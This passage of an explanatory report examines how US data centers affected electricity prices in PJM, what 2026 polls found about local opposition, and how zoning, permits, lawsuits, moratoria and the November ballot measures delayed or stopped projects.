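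The researchers attributed much of the national rise in prices to other causes. Utilities have been spending heavily to replace old poles and wires and protect them against storms. Wildfires raised costs sharply in California, and natural gas prices affected bills wherever gas plants supply much of the power.

Fuel also matters in PJM, where it was the largest cause of a 50% rise in energy prices in 2025, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*, an article on the monitor's annual report. In the first half of 2026, the full cost of wholesale power rose 50% from a year earlier, from $76.16 to $114.50 per MWh. Energy accounted for $23 of that $38 increase and capacity for $13. Data centers' effect on capacity prices can therefore explain at most $11 of the increase, or 29%.

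The timing also suggests that weather and fuel mattered. Energy cost $155 per MWh in January and $82 in February, but from March to June the price stayed below its average for the first half of 2025. Data centers run all year, so they can't be the main explanation for a two-month spike, though they may have made it worse. Bowring, the monitor's president, says data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, but the $11 doesn't include those effects.

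Marcellus Drilling News' *Grid Congestion, Not Gas, Drove Biggest Slice of PJM Price Spike* (2026) instead names crowded power lines as the biggest single cause of the price increase in early 2026. When a line is full, PJM has to run more expensive plants closer to customers. The publication covers the gas industry, which has an interest in clearing gas of blame. New data centers can also crowd the lines.

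Some analysts blame the design of PJM's market. Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, argue that the market came to depend too heavily on short-term prices. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that errors in PJM's reliability model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing energy model. Both arguments are compatible with the monitor's, because data centers can cause a shortage while poor market design makes it more expensive than necessary.

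Data centers have raised bills for many households in PJM, probably by several dollars a month and in some cases by $10 or more. They are not the main reason wholesale power cost so much more in early 2026. Elsewhere, they could have almost no effect on bills or even lower them, depending on how much new equipment a utility must build and who pays for it.

### Making data centers pay their own costs

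In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very big customers, for AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus. A new data center above 25 MW has to show that it can meet its obligations, commit for up to 12 years and pay an exit fee if it cancels. Afterward, the total capacity of data center projects waiting to join AEP Ohio's grid fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The tariff evidently drove away speculative applicants, which spares other customers the cost of lines that nobody would use. It is too early to tell whether household bills are lower as a result.

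Many of these tariffs include minimum payments. Starting in January 2027, Dominion's new terms in Virginia will require customers of 25 MW or more to sign a 14-year contract and pay for at least 85% of the power-line capacity and 60% of the generation they reserve. A campus that reserves 1,000 MW but never draws more than 500 MW would still pay for 850 MW of power-line capacity and 600 MW of generation. This protects other customers if a project turns out smaller than planned, but they still bear some of the risk because the minimums are below 100%.

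A utility's tariff does not change the price in PJM's capacity auction. A data center in Columbus can pay the full cost of its wires and still raise the capacity price in New Jersey. To avoid raising that price, the data center would have to add new generation or stay out of the auction. Buying the output of an existing plant doesn't help, because other customers lose the capacity that the data center gains.

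In January 2026 PJM (2026) chose a voluntary version of this rule, backed by its fast track for new power plants and its planned cutbacks for data centers that bring none. That summer, PJM (2026) told state legislators in a letter that it would leave additional large loads out of future auctions, starting with the one for 2029/30. A later letter from PJM (2026) specified that this means new loads that do not bring their own capacity. The change would stop new data centers from pushing the price up further, but the 21,470 MW already in the 2028/29 forecast would stay. The American Public Power Association reported that the monitor made the same point about its own earlier proposal.

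PJM also planned a separate "backstop" purchase of new capacity to fill the shortfall of about 6.8 GW, but deciding who pays is difficult. The Joint Consumer Advocates objected to charging suppliers that serve no data centers. PJM said the plan depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). According to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026), FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase on the day it was due to start accepting offers.

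The monitor wants to take all data centers out of the main auction. Those without their own generation would buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases due to data centers. Bowring says a separate auction is the only way to keep that promise in PJM, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The idea is sound in principle because data centers would bear both the high price and the risk of a wrong forecast. However, nobody has tried it at this scale, and it would not get power plants built any faster.

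PJM scheduled its next main auction for December 2026, and the forecast behind it may already be out of date. Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) notes that the utility Exelon had cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW since the end of 2025. PJM normally finishes its new forecast in February, which would be two months after the auction. In November, state consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

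## What Americans told pollsters about data centers near them

By the summer of 2026, most Americans opposed having a data center in their community. Higher electricity bills were one of their reasons, although they mentioned water and land more often. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the UMass Amherst Poll, is one of the fullest accounts of who the opponents are and what bothers them. The University of Massachusetts published it on 14 September, ten days before Google announced its first test satellite.

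### The UMass Amherst poll

The pollsters surveyed 1,000 people from 21 to 26 August. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed "the construction of an artificial intelligence data center in your local community." Nearly half strongly opposed it, and only 5% strongly supported it.

| Group | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 11% | 65% | 24% |
| Democrats | 7% | 76% | 17% |
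| Independents | 5% | 67% | 27% |
| Republicans | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The pollsters found no group that favored having a data center nearby. Even among the most committed supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, 25% supported one and 42% opposed it.

UMass Amherst Poll's *August 2026 National Poll* (2026) matched respondents by gender, age, race and education to a target group drawn from a large Census Bureau survey, so that the sample would resemble the country. It then corrected remaining imbalances, including in how people had voted in 2024, by weighting the answers so that some people's counted more than others'.

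A survey of 1,000 people will miss the true national figure by some amount, because chance affects who ends up in the sample. For a result of 65%, the typical miss is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of random samples fall within twice that distance of the true figure, so the margin of error is 3 points either way, and the true figure is probably between 62% and 68%.

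Weighting widens the margin of error because the result depends more heavily on the respondents who are given extra weight. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, reported a "design effect" of 1.68 for its spring survey, meaning that its 1,330 respondents gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 790 people. This widened the margin from 2.7 points to 3.5. UMass Lowell's *Survey of American Adults* (2026) had a margin of about 4 points with 1,000 matched respondents, and UMass Amherst reported a margin of 3.5 points for its poll. A clear majority of Americans was opposed under any of these margins.

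The party figures are less precise. UMass Amherst Poll's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026), an earlier release from the same interviews, lists 440 Democrats and 341 Republicans. The margin of error on the 52% of Republicans who are opposed is more than 5 points even before weighting, so the true share could be slightly under half. But Republican opponents clearly outnumber Republican supporters, and the 24-point gap between the parties is too large to be due to chance.

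Two other surveys with similar questions found almost the same result. In late August, YouGov published *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, and the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that 65% of more than 3,200 adults were opposed.

### The reasons people gave

The UMass Amherst team also asked people to explain their views in their own words, to avoid steering them with a list of choices. AI software then sorted the answers. The largest group, 28%, mentioned the environment or natural resources. Another 15% mentioned land use and local disruption, 13% a general distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility bills and other costs.

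The team asked both supporters and opponents this question and described the results as shares of respondents, so the percentages probably refer to everyone who answered. That is consistent with the four figures adding up to 66%, almost the same as the share of people who oppose a local data center. If the percentages do refer to everyone, and only opponents gave these reasons, then about 43% of opponents mentioned natural resources, 23% land use, 20% distrust of AI and 15% bills. However, Jesse Rhodes, one of the poll's directors, described the answers as people's reasons for opposing data centers, so the percentages could refer to opponents alone, which would not change the ranking.

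Sorting the answers also involves judgment. A written answer saying that tech companies are draining the local river could fit under natural resources or distrust of the industry.

Bills rank last here, but they rank first in surveys that list them as an answer. In a Quinnipiac University survey in March, 72% of the people who opposed a local data center cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The difference probably comes from the question format. People answer an open question with what they think of first, but when given a list, they can also choose concerns they wouldn't have raised themselves. Many Americans evidently believe that data centers raise bills, but fewer think of this first.

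### Local harm or dislike of AI

Rhodes concluded that opposition to local data centers "shouldn't be interpreted as a stand-in" for general fears about AI. Moving chips into space would remove neighbors' worries about water and land but would not reassure people who distrust AI.

In the poll, local reasons outnumbered distrust of AI by about four to one. Gallup found a similar pattern. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans were opposed in March, and in April the firm asked an open-ended question about reasons. Half of the opponents mentioned effects on resources such as water and the power grid, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. Only 14% mentioned a dislike or distrust of AI, and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers.

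People may not know their own reasons for opposing data centers, so it helps to check whether opposition rises and falls with views of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found that it did not. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed (42%, then 39%). People who used AI more were less likely to expect harm from it, but almost as likely to oppose a local data center. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country and 64% opposed a local data center. Among heavy users, the figures were 29% and 60%.

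Trump's supporters are also more likely to favor AI development than a data center near their home. A CNBC survey quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found that nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home.

Other evidence suggests that people object to more than the local nuisance. *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes a survey in which 49% of people said they would rather leave nearby land undeveloped than have a data center on it, even if the land had no other viable use. A new power plant or electrical infrastructure had more support, at 35%, although a power plant can also be noisy and dirty. The pollsters took this as a sign of unease about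 the growth of AI. Gallup has also found less opposition to a local nuclear plant than to a data center, with opposition to a nuclear plant never exceeding 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

Many people also oppose data centers built far from their homes. In April, 53% of voters opposed building them across the United States, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Effects on bills and the climate could explain this, since they reach well beyond the host town, but concern for one's own neighborhood doesn't.

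Rhodes is probably right that opponents think first of local and environmental harm. Growing fear of AI probably doesn't explain the rise in opposition during 2026, because the Annenberg researchers found no such growth. But many Americans already had a low opinion of AI, and that may have made them less willing to tolerate burdens they would accept from another industry. Asking people for their reasons would not easily reveal this. The environmental answers may also overlap with views of AI, since PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about the environmental effects of AI itself.

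### How fast opposition grew

The level of opposition depends so much on the question that comparing different surveys doesn't show whether opposition is rising or falling. In March 2026, about 70% of people were opposed in Gallup's survey and 65% in Quinnipiac's, but 49% were opposed in the Annenberg survey, which ran from mid-February to mid-March. The Annenberg researchers let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, which may explain part of the gap. UMass Amherst's figure for August is lower than Gallup's for March, but that doesn't show that opposition fell.

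Pollsters who repeated their own questions found that opposition to local data centers had risen. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, has run one of the longest series of these polls, and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported its latest result. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) covers data centers within three miles of people's homes. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* covers likely voters and has the newest figure, from a survey on 15–17 November.

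| Survey | Opposed earlier | Opposed later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 42% (September 2025) | 75% (August 2026) | 33 points |
| POLITICO | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | 22 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | 12 points |
| Rasmussen Reports | 52% (summer 2026) | 57% (November 2026) | 5 points |

The Annenberg increase is well outside the margin of error. Each of the two surveys had a margin of 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 5 points. Rasmussen's 5-point rise only just exceeds its equivalent margin of about 4 points.

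Opposition seems to have risen fastest in the spring of 2026. Heatmap's figure rose from 51% in February to about 70% by early June, according to Futurism, and then only about 5 points more by August. The Annenberg surveys cover much the same months. A slower rise after early June would make sense, because fewer people were left to persuade.

The Pew Research Center asked Americans the same questions about the effects of data centers in January and in July–August. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share calling data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%. The largest increase, from 30% to 49%, was in the share calling them mostly bad for the quality of life of people living nearby. More people also called them mostly bad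 for local jobs (24%, up from 15%) and local tax revenue (21%, up from 12%), the benefits developers usually promise, but most still did not.

In March 2025, 51% of voters in a Change Research survey supported building data centers in their local area and 26% were opposed. Opposition rose to 52% by December and 65% by April 2026. Google unveiled Suncatcher during this shift, in November 2025. Two months earlier, Heatmap had found 43% of Americans in favor of a local data center and 42% against. Google's executives could have seen that opinion was turning, but opponents did not yet outnumber supporters by the wide margin of late 2026.

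The backlash may also be limited to the United States. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), based partly on the research firm's international polling, calls it "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment." If so, companies that meet resistance in American towns could consider building data centers in other countries as well as in orbit.

### What voters said in November

Surveys of voters in the midterm elections of 3 November found even more opposition. *Data Center Doldrums*, by the pollster Alex Lundry (2026), collects the main results. The NBC and CBS exit polls each found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community, and the Associated Press found about three-quarters. The networks have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections, so their figures may not be independent. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans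 were opposed.

These figures confirm that the opposition extends to voters. They don't show that it rose by 11 points after the UMass Amherst poll, because that poll surveyed all adults and asked different questions.

The issue's effect on votes is less clear. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) emphasized exit polls in which most voters rated data centers among their top issues. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but about 90% said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also described data centers as a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial one.

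An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai suggests that such questions exaggerate the effect. Shortly before the election, the firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence.

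OpenAI paid for the survey and would benefit if data centers looked politically unimportant. But because respondents were split at random, the 24-point difference almost certainly came from the wording. When the same firm asked voters to name their most important issue, 3% chose data centers.

Voters in ten states decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and received 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. Most of the measures were in places where people already disagreed about data centers, so the results don't represent the whole country. But they show that people near a possible site will vote much as survey respondents say they would.

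### How wording changes the answer

Americans are more likely to oppose a data center the closer it is to their home. Lundry cites a Stockton University survey in which New Jersey voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. In April, Change Research found that 53% of voters opposed data centers nationally, 65% opposed them in their local area, and 73% to 74% opposed one on property near their home.

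Mentioning AI makes much less difference. The same Change Research survey tested two descriptions of data centers, one saying that they power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)" and the other that they "store information and process data." National opposition was 55% with the first and 51% with the second, and answers about local construction barely differed. This supports Rhodes's view that people are not simply reacting to the word "AI," though by April many may have thought of AI with either description.

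Pollsters find more support for data centers when they describe benefits or offer conditions. In its May *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), Napolitan News Service told respondents that data centers power internet service for uses including remote work, telehealth and streaming. Sixteen percent strongly favored having one in their community, about three times the UMass Amherst figure, although the surveys also differed in their dates and samples. Early in the year, voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points, according to Climate Power's *Polling Memo* (2026). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it had an interest in that result.

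Answers also change when a poll offers a compromise. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), published by an AI policy advocacy group, the most popular choice, with 42% of voters, was that data centers have benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29% wanted communities to limit construction because the costs outweigh the benefits, and 14% wanted communities to support construction. Some people who tell other pollsters that they oppose data centers might therefore accept one under stronger rules.

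One outlier is a survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, which found 38% of people in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against, as Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) reported in July. The Annenberg researchers found 61% opposed at about the same time, so Milltown's result deserves little weight as a measure of local opposition. Even so, nearly half of Milltown's respondents backed a temporary ban on construction, and only 16% were against one.

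### Low knowledge and real projects

Many poll respondents know little about data centers. In January, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 25% of adults had heard or read a lot about them, 50% a little and 25% nothing at all. In June, most Americans still felt they did not know a lot about them, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). Opinions based on so little information can change quickly, as they did in 2026.

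Learning more about data centers would not necessarily make people more favorable to them. CBS News found that unfamiliarity added to people's unease, but that people tended not to favor a local data center regardless of how much they felt they knew. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist quoted in the POLITICO story, thinks data centers sound fine to people at first but lose support once people learn about the water and power they use. Developers could still win some people over with specific commitments, such as paying for grid upgrades, but a national survey about a hypothetical data center can't measure how many.

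The polls also don't show how many projects opponents will stop. People who oppose a data center in a survey may not be willing to fight it, which can mean months of hearings and paying legal fees. A national sample of 1,000 has only about one respondent for every three American counties, so it is almost useless for judging opinion in any particular town. A few local officials usually make the decision, and they may care more about tax revenue than about polls, or may give way to a small but determined group of residents.

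Local opponents were stopping data centers more often even before national opinion had fully turned. According to Heatmap figures cited by Caltech, 25 data center projects ended in 2025, up from six in 2024. In September 2025, a Heatmap survey found the public evenly split.

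## How local opposition delays, shrinks or stops a project

A large data center needs approval from several public bodies, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. Most of these bodies must hold a hearing or take written comments before they decide, which gives residents a chance to object. Residents can also sue, petition for a public vote, or vote out the officials who approved the project.

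### The approvals a project needs

Zoning usually comes first. If local rules don't allow a data center on a site, the developer asks the city council or county board to rezone the land, and the law gives these elected officials wide freedom to refuse. If the rules allow data centers only under certain conditions, the developer needs a special permit, also called a conditional use permit, from a council or planning board. That body has to judge the application against criteria in the local code, such as noise and traffic, so the developer has a better chance of overturning a refusal in court than after a refused rezoning.

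Residents can speak at the hearing, hire experts to challenge the developer's studies and lobby council or commission members before the vote. In Wisconsin Rapids, Wisconsin, a group formed in April 2026 to fight a very large data center planned at an old paper mill site. The council rejected the permit 7–0 in October (Conley, 2026, *Wisconsin Rapids common council says ‘no’ to data center permit*). In Allen Park, Michigan, a vote on a small, 26 MW data center was postponed three times before the planning commission denied the site plan in June (Cunningham, 2026, *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park*).

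Officials can also approve a smaller project or attach conditions, such as noise limits and a greater distance from homes. Public pressure can also shrink a project outside a hearing, as when the investor behind the Stratos project in Utah agreed to halve it. At the zoning stage, many developers hold only an option to buy the land, so delay costs them fairly little and they can easily leave. One developer near Atlanta dropped its data center in August and planned housing on the site instead, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026).

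A site that cools its chips by evaporating water also needs a large water supply. In much of the West, a state agency or water court decides who may draw from a river or aquifer, and existing users can formally protest an application. Elsewhere, the local water utility often decides whether it has enough to sell. Resolving a dispute over a water right can take years, so a developer may redesign the site to use less water, though this usually uses more electricity. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply when it halted data center development through 2031, although nobody had proposed a specific project there. Data Center Watch tracks opposition to data centers and belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company.

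Developers who build gas turbines on site need an air permit, usually from a state environmental agency, and diesel backup generators often need one too. Residents can comment on a draft permit and appeal the final one. For the largest sources of pollution, federal law gives the agency up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Developers generate power on site mainly to avoid waiting for the grid, and a long permit delay removes that advantage. Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data center and the lack of public oversight. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the current movement against data centers to that dispute.

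A project can legally go ahead without tax incentives, but they can affect where a developer builds. State legislatures decide whether data centers pay sales tax on their equipment, and cities and counties can lower the data centers' property taxes. If a developer buys $5 billion of equipment in a state with a 6% sales tax, an exemption is worth $300 million, which may be enough to make the developer choose that state over another. Residents can lobby against an incentive or demand a say in it. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided that tax incentives must have voter approval, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that follows state legislation.

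Legislators have also become less eager to offer incentives. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 11% of 473 recent bills on data centers would introduce or increase incentives, compared with 32% of 308 bills in a review a year earlier. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, but the choice of which bills to count is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

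Finally, the utility has to agree to serve the site, and a state commission usually approves the rates, special contracts and new power plants involved. Residents can comment, and consumer advocates can join the case as formal parties, call witnesses and appeal. A delay here means the site gets electricity later, and the finished buildings earn nothing until then. A state can also stop connections for everyone. Texas did so in the summer of 2026, pending an audit by ERCOT, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert to developers from the law firm McGuireWoods.

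### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends mostly on how much the developer has already spent. In early 2026 the city council of Janesville, Wisconsin, was considering an 800 MW campus estimated to cost $8 billion (Ballotpedia, 2026). Suppose the developer of such a campus has spent $400 million on land, design and deposits, and its financing costs 8% a year. Each month of delay then costs about $2.7 million. If the developer has spent $4 billion, each month costs about $27 million.

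Delay also postpones the developer's income. At a rent of $100 per kilowatt a month, a fully leased 800 MW campus would earn $80 million a month. The developer would still collect most of that money later, unless a tenant that needs computing by a certain date goes elsewhere or the project loses its place in the queue for a grid connection. A six-month permit dispute may cost very little if the connection is still three years away.

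Opponents have their best chance early, when a developer can move to another town cheaply. After construction starts, a developer has more reason to keep fighting or offer concessions.

### Westfield, Massachusetts

A long delay put Servistar Realties' multibillion-dollar data center in Westfield, Massachusetts, at risk after the city had granted it a special permit. Under state law, such a permit lapses if the developer has not made substantial use of it within a set period of no more than three years, unless there is good cause for the delay. Servistar asked for another three years.

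About a hundred tradesmen rallied for the Servistar data center in Westfield on 15 September 2026, while about a dozen residents came to oppose it (Paleologopoulos, 2026, *As Westfield data center permit vote looms*). A month later, the planning board unanimously denied the project's special permit extension, citing a lack of good cause (Porter, 2026, *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*).

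The board's stated ground for its vote was the developer's reason for needing more time, so the vote doesn't show that the board accepted residents' objections to the data center itself. But if Servistar had started building sooner, it would not have needed a new vote after opinion had turned. *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (Gelinas, 2026) reports that nearby Holyoke had already banned AI data centers citywide in June, the first community in Massachusetts to do so, after weeks of protest over a 20 MW proposal.

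### Jobs, taxes and China

Construction workers have good reason to support these projects, because most of the jobs are in construction. A 2024 study by Virginia's legislative audit commission found that about 1,500 people work on a typical 250,000-square-foot data center at the peak of construction. Once open, the building employs about 50 people full-time, around half of them contractors. A campus of ten such buildings would have about 500 permanent workers, enough to help a small town but few for an investment of several billion dollars. The construction jobs last only a year or two at each building, although a region that keeps approving data centers can provide steady work.

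The tax argument is stronger because a data center contains expensive equipment but sends no children to local schools and adds little traffic after construction. In the five Virginia localities where the industry is most established, the commission found that data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. The benefit depends on how much tax revenue officials give up to attract the project. Texas's sales tax exemption alone is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to research by the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A host town can gain property tax while the state loses sales tax.

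The large technology companies also argue that they need the data centers to stay ahead of China in AI, according to *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is a reason to build enough data centers somewhere in the country, but it gives Westfield little reason to accept one if the developer can build the same capacity in another state. The argument becomes more persuasive if most towns refuse.

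Other supporters have attacked the opponents. President Trump said that communities resisting data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, 2026). Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the opposition "lunacy" (WHYY, *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026). Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY that data centers have few advocates beyond the AI companies. The rally in Westfield shows that building workers can be advocates too.

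Protection from higher bills may win over more residents than a promise of clean power. GoodPower and the polling group Data for Progress showed people hypothetical projects and measured how each project's design affected support. Replacing gas with solar power raised support less than protecting residents from higher electricity rates, according to Heatmap News' *GoodPower Is Sussing Out What People Actually Want from Data Centers* (2026). Developers can't always promise that protection on their own, because a utility's rates and PJM's capacity auction also determine what households pay.

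### Lawsuits, referendums and defeated officials

After officials approve a project, neighbors can ask a court to overturn the approval, usually by arguing that officials broke a procedural rule or misapplied the local code. Even a weak case can slow a project, since lenders may not want to finance construction while a judge could still cancel the permit. Google's data center project in Hermantown, Minnesota, won unanimous council votes in October 2026 but still faced three lawsuits, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026).

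A lawsuit overturned the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, after an election failed to prevent it. The chair of the county board, who supported the plan, lost a primary election in June 2023, but the outgoing board approved the rezoning that December, before the new members took office. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper public notice.

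In some places, residents can force a public vote by collecting signatures. Opponents in Janesville used this method to propose requiring voters' approval for any project in the city that costs more than $450 million. Voters decided four local measures on data centers in 2026 up to 11 August, and favored tighter limits in all four, according to Ballotpedia (2026). A required referendum adds months to a project and makes it harder to finance, since a developer can satisfy every official and still lose the vote. Some states also let voters recall local officials before their terms end. The threat of a recall can influence a council even if nobody collects enough signatures.

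### Moratoria and state laws

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to new approvals. Officials use the time to write rules on matters such as noise, water and distance from homes. A moratorium can be worse for a developer than a slow hearing, because until it ends the developer cannot get a permit even by offering concessions.

By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction. Some of these governments acted before any developer applied. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium in June. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August after developers approached neighboring communities. Superior, Wisconsin, paused projects for a year after Google proposed a data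 center in neighboring Hermantown. Data Center Watch described these early restrictions as a new phase, in which a developer can face uncertain rules even in a place with no active dispute.

Some city councils have decided against halting data center development. In October, the council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, rejected a moratorium and declined to create a commission to study the effects of very large developments, according to Green's *Fort Wayne City Council nixes data center moratorium* (2026). In November, the Minneapolis council narrowly voted to decide on each new data center individually, which was the second choice of those who wanted a ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026).

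State legislators have proposed many data center moratoria but enacted few. Lawmakers in at least 11 states were considering them in March, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026), and McGuireWoods counted at least 15 states by August. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April.

New York became the first state with a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July. The order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 MW or more, but exempts sites that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expected the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just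 Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In June, the legislature had passed a broader one-year moratorium covering sites above 20 MW. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Hochul's office called the bill complicated and said it needed more work with legislators.

Most new state laws regulate data centers without halting them. By the time most 2026 legislative sessions ended, 16 states had enacted a total of 30 laws, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026). That year's bills mainly concerned energy and water costs, cuts to financial incentives, and moratoriums. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of Brookings also prefer regulation to moratoriums and call for holding companies accountable. A pause does nothing about data centers already running,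 and its value depends on the rules officials write before it ends.

### What the November elections changed

The local ballot measures of 3 November had the most immediate effect. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, according to Mahoney. With backing from the grassroots group Conserve Ohio, ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict or ban very large data centers, and several of these measures received more than 70% of the vote. A charter works like a town's constitution, so a later council can't simply repeal the change.

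Some of the other measures have no legal force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts advisory questions along with binding bans, megawatt limits and zoning votes. Officials can ignore an advisory vote, although they may not want to before their next election.

The results for state offices could matter more, but they had changed little by early December because the new governors had not taken office. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Maine's, Hannah Pingree, have called for a pause on construction. Pingree may have an easier time because Maine's legislature has passed a moratorium before. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates and power plants, for the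 first time since 1996. The commission can make data centers pay more of their own costs, but local governments decide on zoning.

These victories show candidates that they can win while calling for a pause, which makes it safer for other officials to support one. Political groups that favor the industry spent millions of dollars with little success. But the victories don't prove that data centers decided the elections. Ruddock noted that statewide contests rarely depend on a single issue, and in September Data Center Watch had found "limited evidence" that positions on data centers consistently determine results.

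### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted count of data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

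The number of active opposition groups followed a similar pattern, rising from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026), but only to 843 in the next report. The smaller second-quarter figures don't necessarily mean that opposition weakened. Developers may have started to avoid hostile towns, and the project count can't include projects that were never announced because a moratorium was already in place.

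The dollar totals call for caution because they combine projects that opponents stopped with projects that may only be delayed. They also rely on announced costs, since none of these data centers has been built. Many might never have been built even without opposition, because some proposals are duplicates or speculative. After AEP Ohio introduced its tariff for large loads, only 13 GW of the roughly 30 GW in its queue remained. If the same share of Data Center Watch's projects had been serious, its total of $198 billion for the first half of 2026 would fall to about $86 billion.

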